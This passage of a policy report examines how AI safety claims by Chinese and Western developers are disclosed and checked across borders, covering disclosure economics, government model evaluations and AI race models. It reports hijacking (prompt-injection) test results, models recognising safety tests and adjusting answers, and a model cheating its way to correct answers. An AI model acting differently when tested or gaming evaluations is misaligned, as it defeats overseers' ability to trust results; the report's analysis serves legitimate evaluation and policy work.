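Publishing can also be politically risky for a Chinese company, both at home and abroad. The most concrete evidence for any of these explanations is a January 2025 Reuters report, cited by the Future of Life Institute, that Beijing had told DeepSeek "not to engage with the media without approval". An order like that would discourage staff from answering a survey by an American nonprofit, even if the company were willing.

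Some DeepSeek staff have still spoken publicly since the order. In September 2025 the company's head of AI governance spoke at a conference about ethical guardrails. Later that year one of its researchers, Chen Deli, told a state-backed technology conference that AI could be dangerous for society and the job market. Staff can apparently get approval, at least for general remarks at events in China. Neither speaker presented test results for a particular model.

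A foreign government could also use a Chinese company's admissions against it. American officials have accused all three Chinese companies of supporting China's military, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny. A published finding that a model was good at hacking would give those officials another argument for restrictions. If fear of this determined what the companies disclosed, they would probably avoid foreign surveys, say least about cyber and biological risks, and prefer tests that do not name them. Most of the results that China's CAICT published in 2025 were anonymous. But anonymity would also suit a company that only wanted to avoid embarrassment, and Z.ai answered the Institute's questions even though it faces the same accusation as the other two.

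A reputation for building dangerous models can hurt a company in the United States too, as happened to Anthropic with the export controls of June 2026. OpenAI still published its finding about Astra two months later, but unlike a company that sells only in China, it also had to consider California's disclosure law.

### "A Western lens"

Chinese developers have objected to comparisons like these. In February 2026, The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* reported that Chinese industry insiders believed companies were reducing AI risks in their own way and should not be judged from a Western perspective. The developers stressed the importance of cultural context.

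They have a point about some indicators. Marking down a Chinese company for ignoring a G7 questionnaire would be unreasonable, and an index based mainly on voluntary documents can miss what a company does because the law requires it. The Future of Life Institute partly accepted this in December 2025, when its reviewers commended Chinese companies for following binding rules on labelling AI-generated content. It concluded that such rules gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some indicators.

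The objection is less persuasive for severe risks. Countries can reasonably disagree about which political statements a chatbot should make, but a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers is dangerous in any culture. If a company has its own way of reducing that danger, outsiders can't judge whether it works without some description of it. Z.ai said in its survey response that it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI controllable and safe, but had not published it because the field was developing rapidly and many uncertainties remained. That reason is practical, not cultural. American developers face the same uncertainties, but they publish frameworks and revise them later, sometimes for the worse.

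The reviewers in turn accused the Chinese companies of leaving too much to the government. The July 2026 edition's recommendations to Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek call complete deference to official guidance "complete passivity" in the face of existential risks from highly advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute wants the companies to do safety research on their own initiative.

This criticism is in some tension with the rest of the edition, which concludes that the world can no longer rely on AI companies to govern themselves and calls for outside verification. A Chinese company could fairly ask why reviewers call it passive for deferring to its regulator when they want more regulation of companies in California. The best answer is that China's binding rules do not yet cover the risks in question, so a company that does only what the rules require may do nothing about those risks.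 The criticism is also hard to verify for DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, because reviewers know so little about what either does in private. No company did well on existential safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, and Meta, xAI, Mistral and the three Chinese companies all got an F.

### What nine companies can prove

Most of these explanations apply to all three Chinese companies, which share a regulator, a political system, a habit of releasing weights and a risk of American sanctions. The grades could look much as they do now even if only one of these factors caused all the silence. Mistral helps a little in separating the explanations, because it releases weights but is not under Beijing's authority. But it is only one company, and its leaders' scepticism about extreme risks could by itself account for its low grades. xAI is American, well funded and still fairly uncommunicative, but it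 may be an exception.

The sample is also narrow. The Institute chose companies mainly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April 2026, so it left out Chinese developers such as Baidu, Tencent and Moonshot AI. Adding one very open or very secretive company could noticeably change the Chinese average. If a fourth Chinese company had matched Google DeepMind's 2.7 for information sharing, the average would have risen from 0.9 to 1.35, and the gap with the American companies would have shrunk by about a third.

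Watching the same company under different rules would be more informative. Suppose one of Alibaba's models came under California's law. If Alibaba then published detailed results in English but nothing in China, legal duties would look more important than corporate culture. If it kept the model out of California to avoid publishing, political risk or a real reluctance to disclose would become more likely explanations. Meta offers a smaller test of the same kind. Its nationality stayed the same, but it went from answering neither 2025 edition of the survey to answering in 2026, after a change of leadership and the start of California's law.

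## Can a safety claim made in one country be checked in another?

Mistral and the three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index all got an F for risk assessment, but reviewers often could not tell whether a company had skipped the tests or withheld the results. Economists have studied what outsiders should infer from such silence, but their answer holds only under fairly strict conditions. When those conditions aren't met, someone outside the company has to test the model. Testers in the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and China have all started to examine foreign models, and Chinese models are much easier for them to examine than American ones.

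### What silence tells an outsider

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why companies might publish their results even if no law requires it. Suppose each company has a safety score between 0 and 100 that only it knows, and all scores are equally likely. It can publish the true score at no cost or stay silent, but it cannot lie. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume that each company has the average score of 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. Once those companies publish, the silent ones average 25, so every company above 25 has a reason to publish too. The same reasoning repeats at 12.5 and at ever lower scores, until nearly every company has published and outsiders assume that a silent company has the worst possible score.

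Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this reasoning fails if some companies have nothing to publish and outsiders cannot tell which. A custom of silence has the same effect. Let *q* be the share of companies that never publish, whatever their score. The other companies publish only if their score is higher than *t*, the score outsiders assume a silent company has.

The silent companies are then a mixture. A share *q* is silent by custom and has an average score of 50. A share (1 − *q*) × *t*/100 is hiding a low score, with an average of *t*/2. Outsiders' assumption is correct only if the whole mixture averages *t*, which requires that

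*q*(50 − *t*) = (1 − *q*)*t*²/200

The left side is how much the average rises because good companies customarily stay silent, and the right side is how much it falls because low scores are hidden. The solution is *t* = 100 × √*q*/(1 + √*q*).

| Share silent by custom (*q*) | Score below which the others stay silent (*t*) | Share of all companies that are silent | True average of those hiding a low score |
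|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | Not applicable |
| 0.1 | 24 | 32% | 12 |
| 0.25 | 33 | 50% | 17 |
| 0.5 | 41 | 71% | 21 |

If a tenth of companies never publish their scores out of custom, almost a third of all companies end up not publishing, and about two thirds of those are hiding a low score.

Suppose that half the companies are in a country where nobody publishes and half are in a country with no such custom. Outsiders who ignore nationality will assume that every silent company scores 41. In the second country, 41% of companies will stay silent and, on average, look about twice as safe as they are. Companies in the first country will be underrated as a group, because their true average is 50. One country's custom of silence can therefore help weak companies in another, partly by harming its own good ones.

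Outsiders could prevent this by judging each country separately, treating an American company's silence as an admission of a bad result and reading little into a Chinese company's. But American companies differ greatly in how much they publish, so nationality is an unreliable guide to which companies are silent by custom. Being lenient about Chinese companies' silence would also protect any that were hiding a bad result.

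The figures also assume that companies know their own scores and that outsiders know *q* and the range of scores. They assume that publishing has no drawbacks, which is untrue for a Chinese company that fears American sanctions or for any company whose test record contains a working attack. Finally, they assume that companies that are silent by custom are, on average, as safe as the rest. If those companies tend to test less and are less safe as a result, outsiders should rate silent companies lower, and more of the other companies would publish.

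Everyone must also agree on what counts as a good score, and they often disagree when a test measures dangerous capabilities. In August 2026 Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The same announcement might worry a regulator and attract a security company.

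The theory would have misled outsiders about the previous model in the series, GLM-5.2. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's testing office, Z.ai reported coding results but none for cyber abilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. In a hijacking attack, an attacker plants instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. A reader who took silence as a bad sign would have expected poor results on all three. But in CAISI's own tests, no publicly known hijacking attack succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model was less robust than closed American models but probably more robust than other open-weight ones. Z.ai apparently missed a chance to publicize a good result. It may never have run the test, which would be a case of the kind Dye described, or it may have thought that customers would not care.

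### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI published at least six evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026. The first compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In simulations, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow a hijacker's instructions.

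Besides safety, CAISI compared the models' prices, tracked downloads of DeepSeek's models, and measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. A Chinese developer would struggle to do well on that measure and also satisfy the Chinese officials who check chatbots for content security. The two governments want opposite results on political content, so no shared test of it could satisfy both, whereas hijacking is a fault in either country.

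In later evaluations, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. By April 2026, DeepSeek's V4-Pro had overtaken it but was still about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Chinese model | Date of CAISI's test or publication | Main result |
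|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind American models on almost every benchmark |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind overall |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar overall to an American model released six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 (with Britain's AISI) | July 2026 | Better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, far behind the best American models |
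| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Most cyber-capable open-weight model |

CAISI uses a method from the statistics of school exams to compare models that have not all taken the same tests. It assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points weaker has odds of 1 to 10, or a chance of about 9%. CAISI calculated the overall scores in its GLM-5.2 report using results from 35 models and 15 benchmarks.

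A single score can hide large differences between a model's skills. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, about four points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. PortBench is CAISI's own private test, so developers are unlikely to have trained their models on the answers.

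The GLM-5.2 report also shows that outsiders can check a Chinese developer's claims without its help. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA Diamond and on a mathematics benchmark. It disputed Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On CAISI's private coding test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

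Small choices by the tester affect the scores. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. A careless or hostile tester could leave out such a prompt and make a model look worse without falsifying anything. Scores for the same model on the same benchmark also vary. In CAISI's report of 8 July, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, the Chrome benchmark on which OpenAI's Astra later scored 100%. The joint assessment that UK AISI and CAISI published two weeks after that report gives GLM-5.2 24%. The difference is too small to change the ranking of these models, but a rule that restricted every model above a fixed score could treat the same model differently depending on who tested it.

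Chinese objections have been about who runs the tests as well as the tests themselves. In February 2026, developers complained about being judged from a Western perspective. A report from the World Internet Conference, a forum organised by China's internet regulator, said that only a few countries take part in cross-border safety evaluations of frontier models. According to Concordia AI, the report called for a system centred on the United Nations with broader participation. Such a system would address who controls the tests, but not whether CAISI's numbers are right.

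Between July and August, Z.ai went from reporting no cyber results for GLM-5.2 to warning the public about GLM-5.3. CAISI's report may have encouraged this change, but the new model's abilities alone could explain it.

### Open weights need no permission

CAISI could run all these tests on GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had released the weights. CAISI downloaded them from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own servers, so Z.ai could not refuse the tests, watch them or adjust the model during testing. CAISI tested the American models through the companies' cloud services. To measure those models' full abilities, it also needed versions with some safeguards switched off, which only the owner of a closed model can provide.

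The China specialist Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that many Chinese companies release open weights, whereas most of the top American models are closed (Chan (2026)). American officials can therefore examine most leading Chinese models whenever they like, while Chinese officials need the consent of an American company, and perhaps of the White House, to examine the leading American models as closely.

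The test of Kimi K3 gives some idea of how much access to the weights matters. The British and American institutes published their results on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot AI planned to release the weights. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of the way the model was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 did not run its own code on the target in any of those tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. It completed AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the strongest closed models. The tests showed a clear gap but were less thorough than CAISI's work on GLM-5.2.

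Open weights also have a disadvantage for a developer that wants a fair comparison. CAISI tested the American models' safeguards as the public gets them, including the companies' filters. It tested GLM-5.2 without any added filters and did not test Z.ai's own service. CAISI warned that the official services might give different results, especially on safeguards. Its method makes sense for a company that wants to run GLM-5.2 on its own computers, but Z.ai's chatbot may be better protected than the version CAISI tested.

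An American company might find it hard to distinguish a Chinese laboratory testing its closed model for safety from a competitor copying it. American companies suspect Chinese developers of distillation, which means using a stronger model's answers to train a weaker one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported large distillation campaigns, some spread over many accounts to hide who was behind them. A safety evaluation can also involve thousands of unusual questions. Registering the tester in advance would help, but the company could then treat the tester differently from other customers.

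The asymmetry may shrink, but not in a way that would help anyone check safety claims. Cheung and Wang (2026) conclude in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Beijing is moving towards a three-tier system. Companies could release basic models freely, more advanced ones would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China. American testers would then lose access to the Chinese models they most wanted to examine, unless the two governments made another arrangement.

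### A Chinese laboratory tests Western models

Chinese organizations have also evaluated foreign models. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a detailed process for monitoring and managing severe risks, along with an analysis of how several Chinese and foreign models performed against it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls this a significant step for a country that had previously paid limited attention to weapons of mass destruction, strategic deception and AI that does its own research.

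The framework sorts risks into three zones. A green model is suitable for routine use, a yellow one needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and a red one should not be developed or deployed further. The laboratory's report placed none of the models in the red zone. Most were yellow for persuasion, and all were green for cyberattacks. The cyberattack finding is now badly out of date, because in 2026 several models completed AISI's simulated network attack from start to finish.

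The Shanghai laboratory used AISI's Inspect software. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark noted that Chinese evaluations were converging with British and American ones in both the risks they studied and their methods. Testers in the three countries can therefore exchange tests without converting them for different software, and no government had to negotiate this. It also didn't depend on whether AI companies usually publish their results, because the test developers had published their own work.

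Two laboratories can use the same testing software and still reach different conclusions. They may rate the same result differently, one as "yellow" and the other as "high". A laboratory that is not allowed to test a closed model without its safeguards will also tend to underestimate what the model can do. The Shanghai team probably had less access to American models than CAISI did, which would make its comparison least reliable for the strongest closed models.

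Political restrictions can also discourage researchers from sharing their findings across borders. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a prominent Chinese research institute, on its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed organisations. The list does not forbid non-commercial contact, but it is unclear how much contact is allowed on a technical subject like AI. A Western scientist could reasonably worry that sharing an unpublished test with the academy would break the rules.

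### Models that recognise the test

Even a tester with full access may get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In June 2026, Neo Research, an independent laboratory in Singapore, checked for this using a version of an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation where its goals or continued operation are under threat. The researchers measured how often each model recognised the situation as a test and adjusted its answers.

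| Model | Developer | Score for recognising the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 60% |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 17% |

The scores come from The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The headline is true but incomplete, since the American model had the highest score of any that Neo Research tested. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to limited capability rather than honesty. The model's written reasoning showed that it had recognised the fictional scenario, but they thought it could not act on this consistently. Clement Neo, one of the laboratory's founders, thought the main difference between the countries was that Western companies such as Anthropic had invested heavily in research to address this kind of risk, while Chinese companies had concentrated on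 capability benchmarks.

The finding weakens some comparisons more than others. A model that completes a simulated cyberattack must be able to do so, whether or not it knew the network was a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Suppose Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both refused to blackmail a fictional manager in 95% of trials. Claude would have recognised the test far more often, so outsiders could infer less from its refusals about how it behaves in ordinary use. A table that reported only the refusal rates would make the two models look equally safe.

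China's filing procedure has the same problem because it relies on a model behaving the same way after launch as it did in testing, as The Next Web points out. American and British tests of model behaviour rely on this too, and a government cannot remove the problem by making companies publish more results. Testers can read a model's reasoning for signs that it noticed the test, and publish how often they found them next to the main result.

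### From a safety finding to a trade argument

Tests of GLM-5.3 show how well outsiders can check a foreign model and how quickly the results become political. Z.ai announced the model with its warning on 14 August 2026 and released the weights about two weeks later. On 17 September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Twelve days later Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, published its own analysis. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools without human help, much like Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview.

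The outside tests therefore supported Z.ai's claim about the model's ability, but they gave less support to its promise to strengthen safety controls before the release. Fasano and colleagues tested the safeguards and judged that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful protection against misuse, although they acknowledged that defenders could also benefit from the model. They contrasted this with Anthropic's models, whose safeguards had held up in Anthropic's own tests. A company that sells access to closed models gains if customers believe that a free competitor is unsafe. The finding may still be correct, but readers have more reason to want a second opinion on the comparison of safeguards than on the model's hacking ability, which CAISI had already assessed.

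On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives used both findings in a report on Chinese open-weight models. Their investigation began in April with inquiries into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee cite "an American frontier AI developer", evidently Anthropic, and NIST on GLM-5.3, and conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

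The chairmen's concerns were also commercial. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), describes American companies as choosing between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The report argues that the United States has no competitively priced open-weight alternative. It compares the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Its 12 recommendations include building American open-weight models and barring Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

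The danger is real. The chairmen cite public reports that a hacker who broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 had used a Chinese testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. But it is a weak argument for some of the proposed restrictions, because a hacker could still download a Chinese model if DoorDash stopped using it for customer service. The findings on cyber abilities support better defences and perhaps controls on the release of weights, including the weights of American models. They are much weaker evidence that an American company is unsafe when it uses a Chinese model.

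In another finding, which supports a ban more directly, the chairmen warn that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is possible, because a developer might hide a weakness that appears only in rare circumstances. But the argument leaves a Chinese company no way to show by testing that its model is safe. Washington can use a bad result as evidence against the company and answer a good one by saying the test may have missed something. Under the disclosure theory, silence is then a sensible choice even for a company with a fairly safe model, because publishing can hurt it and outsiders do not fully believe the score.

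Congress may expand the use of safety findings as advertising for American models. In September 2026 it advanced a bill to promote American open-source models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Chinese officials help Chinese companies in a similar way when they criticise closed models as impossible to audit. In both countries, even a true statement about a foreign product's weaknesses can be used to promote domestic products.

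### What would make a rival's evaluation credible?

Publishing the method helps most when the weights are open. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives the version of the model, the settings, the software and the budget for each task. ExploitBench is also public, so a sceptical engineer at Z.ai or a university in Beijing could rerun it with the same weights. They could not repeat PortBench or the tests of hijacking and safeguards, because CAISI keeps those private. Keeping some tests private is reasonable, since developers could otherwise train their models on them and the safeguard questions might help an attacker. CAISI could let a tester whom both sides trust inspect the questions without publishing them. NIST has also asked for public comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, and a Chinese laboratory could in principle send some.

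A safety claim is more persuasive when testers with different interests replicate it. After CAISI and Anthropic, the security company Irregular examined GLM-5.3. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in a separate evaluation. A tester who counts only correct answers could therefore overestimate what such a model can do without cheating. On 30 October, Japan's AI safety institute published its own note and detailed report. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

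CAISI and Britain's AISI also reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2. Both placed it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, although AISI found that it performed more like the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. This agreement makes it unlikely that CAISI invented or seriously distorted its results. It does less to rule out a shared bias, because the two institutes use the same software and some of the same benchmarks. A replication by the Shanghai AI Laboratory would be stronger evidence than another by an American ally. The laboratory would need only the published weights and a description of the tests.

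Neutrality is the hardest condition to meet. CAISI, which the US government has now renamed CAISSI, does not claim to be neutral. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards. When CAISI released its DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The results might have been the same without that statement, but a Chinese reader would have found them easier to accept.

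CAISI's choice of what to publish is a more serious problem than its tone. It has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased American models, but its recent public assessments have all been of Chinese models. American models appear in them mainly for comparison. Readers can learn that GPT-5.5 is better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, a useful finding that does not reflect entirely well on OpenAI, but they cannot see what CAISI concluded about GPT-5.5 by itself.

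A United Nations body would look more neutral, but it would need specialists whom developers now hire at high salaries, and American companies would have to give it their closed models. Smaller independent testers are easier to set up. Neo Research is in neither the United States nor China, and it gave its worst score to an American model even though it had based its test on one by that model's developer. Its example also suggests that a tester that is not neutral can be judged by whether it publishes results that reflect badly on its own side. Britain's AISI has published such results about American models, on which Britain relies. CAISI could earn some of the same trust by publishing an equally full report on an American model, including the model's weaknesses.

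## Would more openness between rivals make AI safer?

A foreign laboratory can test an open-weight model without asking anyone, but it can learn what went wrong inside the company that built the model, or how the company's own testers work, only if the company or its government shares that information. Whether they should share it depends largely on what kind of information it is. In formal models built by economists and political scientists, news about how capable a rival's AI is can make a race either more or less dangerous. The case for sharing safety methods and warnings is stronger, but some of that information would also help attackers.

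### Why tell a rival anything?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Mythos Preview model had found serious flaws in widely used software. It set up Project Glasswing to help selected organisations fix their systems. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), reports that the project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries but included no Chinese institutions. Yet a flaw in common software is as dangerous to hospitals in China as in the United States, and criminals who take over computers in one country can use them to attack another.

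Sharing could also improve the tests, because teams that compare their methods can catch each other's mistakes. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) compares AI testing to car crash tests and notes that tests in the United States and China are still at an early stage and mostly not standardised.

Openness might also reduce fear. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

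But the same openness can help a rival catch up, reveal how a country defends its power grid, or give a criminal a working method of attack. A spy agency can use a model like Mythos to find the same flaws that a bank's security team would look for. When a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos, Anthropic refused.

### How knowledge can make a race more dangerous

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), provides an argument for secrecy. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

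Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.8. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.9 and the weaker one chooses 0.3, their scores are 0.3 and 0.5. The weaker team wins, and because its safety level is 0.3, its AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team then chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the other is doing. The result depends on what the teams know about capabilities:

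- **Neither team knows any capability, including its own.** If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth *e* × *s*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the half of races that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/2*e*, or at complete safety if µ/2*e* is more than 1.
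- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability *x* chooses *x*/(1 + *e*), again up to a limit of 1. Weak teams therefore take the most risk.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** The leader's safety level is the gap between the two capabilities divided by *e*, up to a limit of 1. A close race is therefore the most dangerous.

Suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.8, enmity is 1, and µ is 2. If neither team knows anything about capabilities, both choose complete safety and there is no risk. If each knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.6 and 0.4, the stronger team wins, and the risk is 40%.

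If the teams know both capabilities, the leader can no longer keep its safety level at 0.6. The laggard could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.2, and would do so because it prefers a 20% chance of success to a rival's victory, which it considers worthless. The leader has to lower its level to 0.4, where the laggard could not overtake it even by taking no precautions. The risk rises to 60%, although neither team has become less skilled or more reckless by temperament.

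The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive also give the average risk over all the capabilities that two teams might have.

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (µ) | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Ignorance is always safest, but full knowledge is sometimes safer than partial knowledge, as in the third row. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that can see it is ahead by 0.5 or more takes no risk, while a weak team that cannot see its rival cuts corners even if the rival is far behind.

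When µ is large, openness looks worse. If teams know only their own capabilities, a disaster requires a weak winner, so both teams must be weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/µ². If they also know each other's capabilities, the teams need only be close in capability for a disaster to be possible, and the chance of that falls more slowly, as 1/µ.

Real companies can't choose complete ignorance. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could argue that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now test their models constantly, and the US government's testers publish estimates of how many months Chinese models are behind. The useful comparison is therefore between the last two columns, and neither is always safer in the model. The model does support reducing enmity, which lowers the risk at every level of knowledge.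 Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder this by making trust harder to build.

### What if luck matters?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the set-up but use two states instead of several teams and let luck affect the result. How much a small lead matters depends on what they call the race's "decisiveness", *m*. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50.

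Openness then leads states to compete less if they discover a wide gap, but to cut their precautions if they discover a narrow one. When luck matters a lot, cutting precautions gains a state little, so the first effect is stronger. In a simulation with high enmity (0.9) and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge until *m* reached about 6, and more dangerous at higher values.

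It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. DeepSeek overtook Moonshot AI as the most capable Chinese developer within about five months, which suggests that a small lead in ordinary products isn't decisive. But if AI begins to speed up its own development, a company a few weeks ahead might stay ahead permanently. Governments would then be more anxious for openness about capabilities, but that openness would also be more dangerous.

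Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that an honest and credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. Their opposite example is the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, a public demonstration that showed the race was close and made the United States hurry.

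The missile example is weaker than it looks, because accurate information did not stop the build-up. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, four years after it learned the truth. The orders may have been hard to cancel by 1961, or fear of the rival's strength may never have been the only motive.

Some experimental evidence also supports worrying about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race, and their position in it affected how often they chose unsafe development. Their general appetite for risk did not explain their choices, but they did become more careful when the risk to themselves was high.

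### Rivals who can respond to each other

Companies and governments watch each other for years, and each can change course when the other does. Both race models leave this out by treating the contest as a single decision. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the capability of a firm developing at full speed. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

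The firms can sometimes hold back without any government's help, because each expects the other to race if it does. Secrecy undermines this deterrent. Suppose a firm that does safety research develops AI at half speed, and a firm can hide its progress for six months. A firm that secretly races will be three months of full-speed development ahead by the time its rival notices, and it will keep that lead even if the rival then races too.

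Transparency makes a difference only at intermediate levels of danger. If the danger is low enough, the firms race no matter what they can see, and if it is high enough, restraint can last even when they see each other's progress late. In between, restraint lasts only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator track their internal models. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

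This is largely consistent with the earlier models, in which a team makes one choice and can use news of a close rival only to decide how much risk to take. A firm that can respond to its rival can also use such news to check that the rival is keeping its side of an arrangement. Openness about capabilities is therefore most useful when it is continuous, covers unreleased models and comes with some understanding about restraint, none of which is true of a single announcement that a rival has nearly caught up.

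### Sharing safety methods instead

These results all concern knowledge of capabilities. A safety method is different because it can reduce how much speed a team must give up to be safe. Suppose that a shared method were added to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and that it halved the speed a team loses for each unit of safety. This would have the same effect on the race as doubling µ. With an enmity of 1, raising µ from 1 to 2 lowers the risk from 67% to 42% if the teams know both capabilities, and to 33% if each knows only its own. In this example, the lower risk gives a leader a reason to share the method even with a hostile rival.

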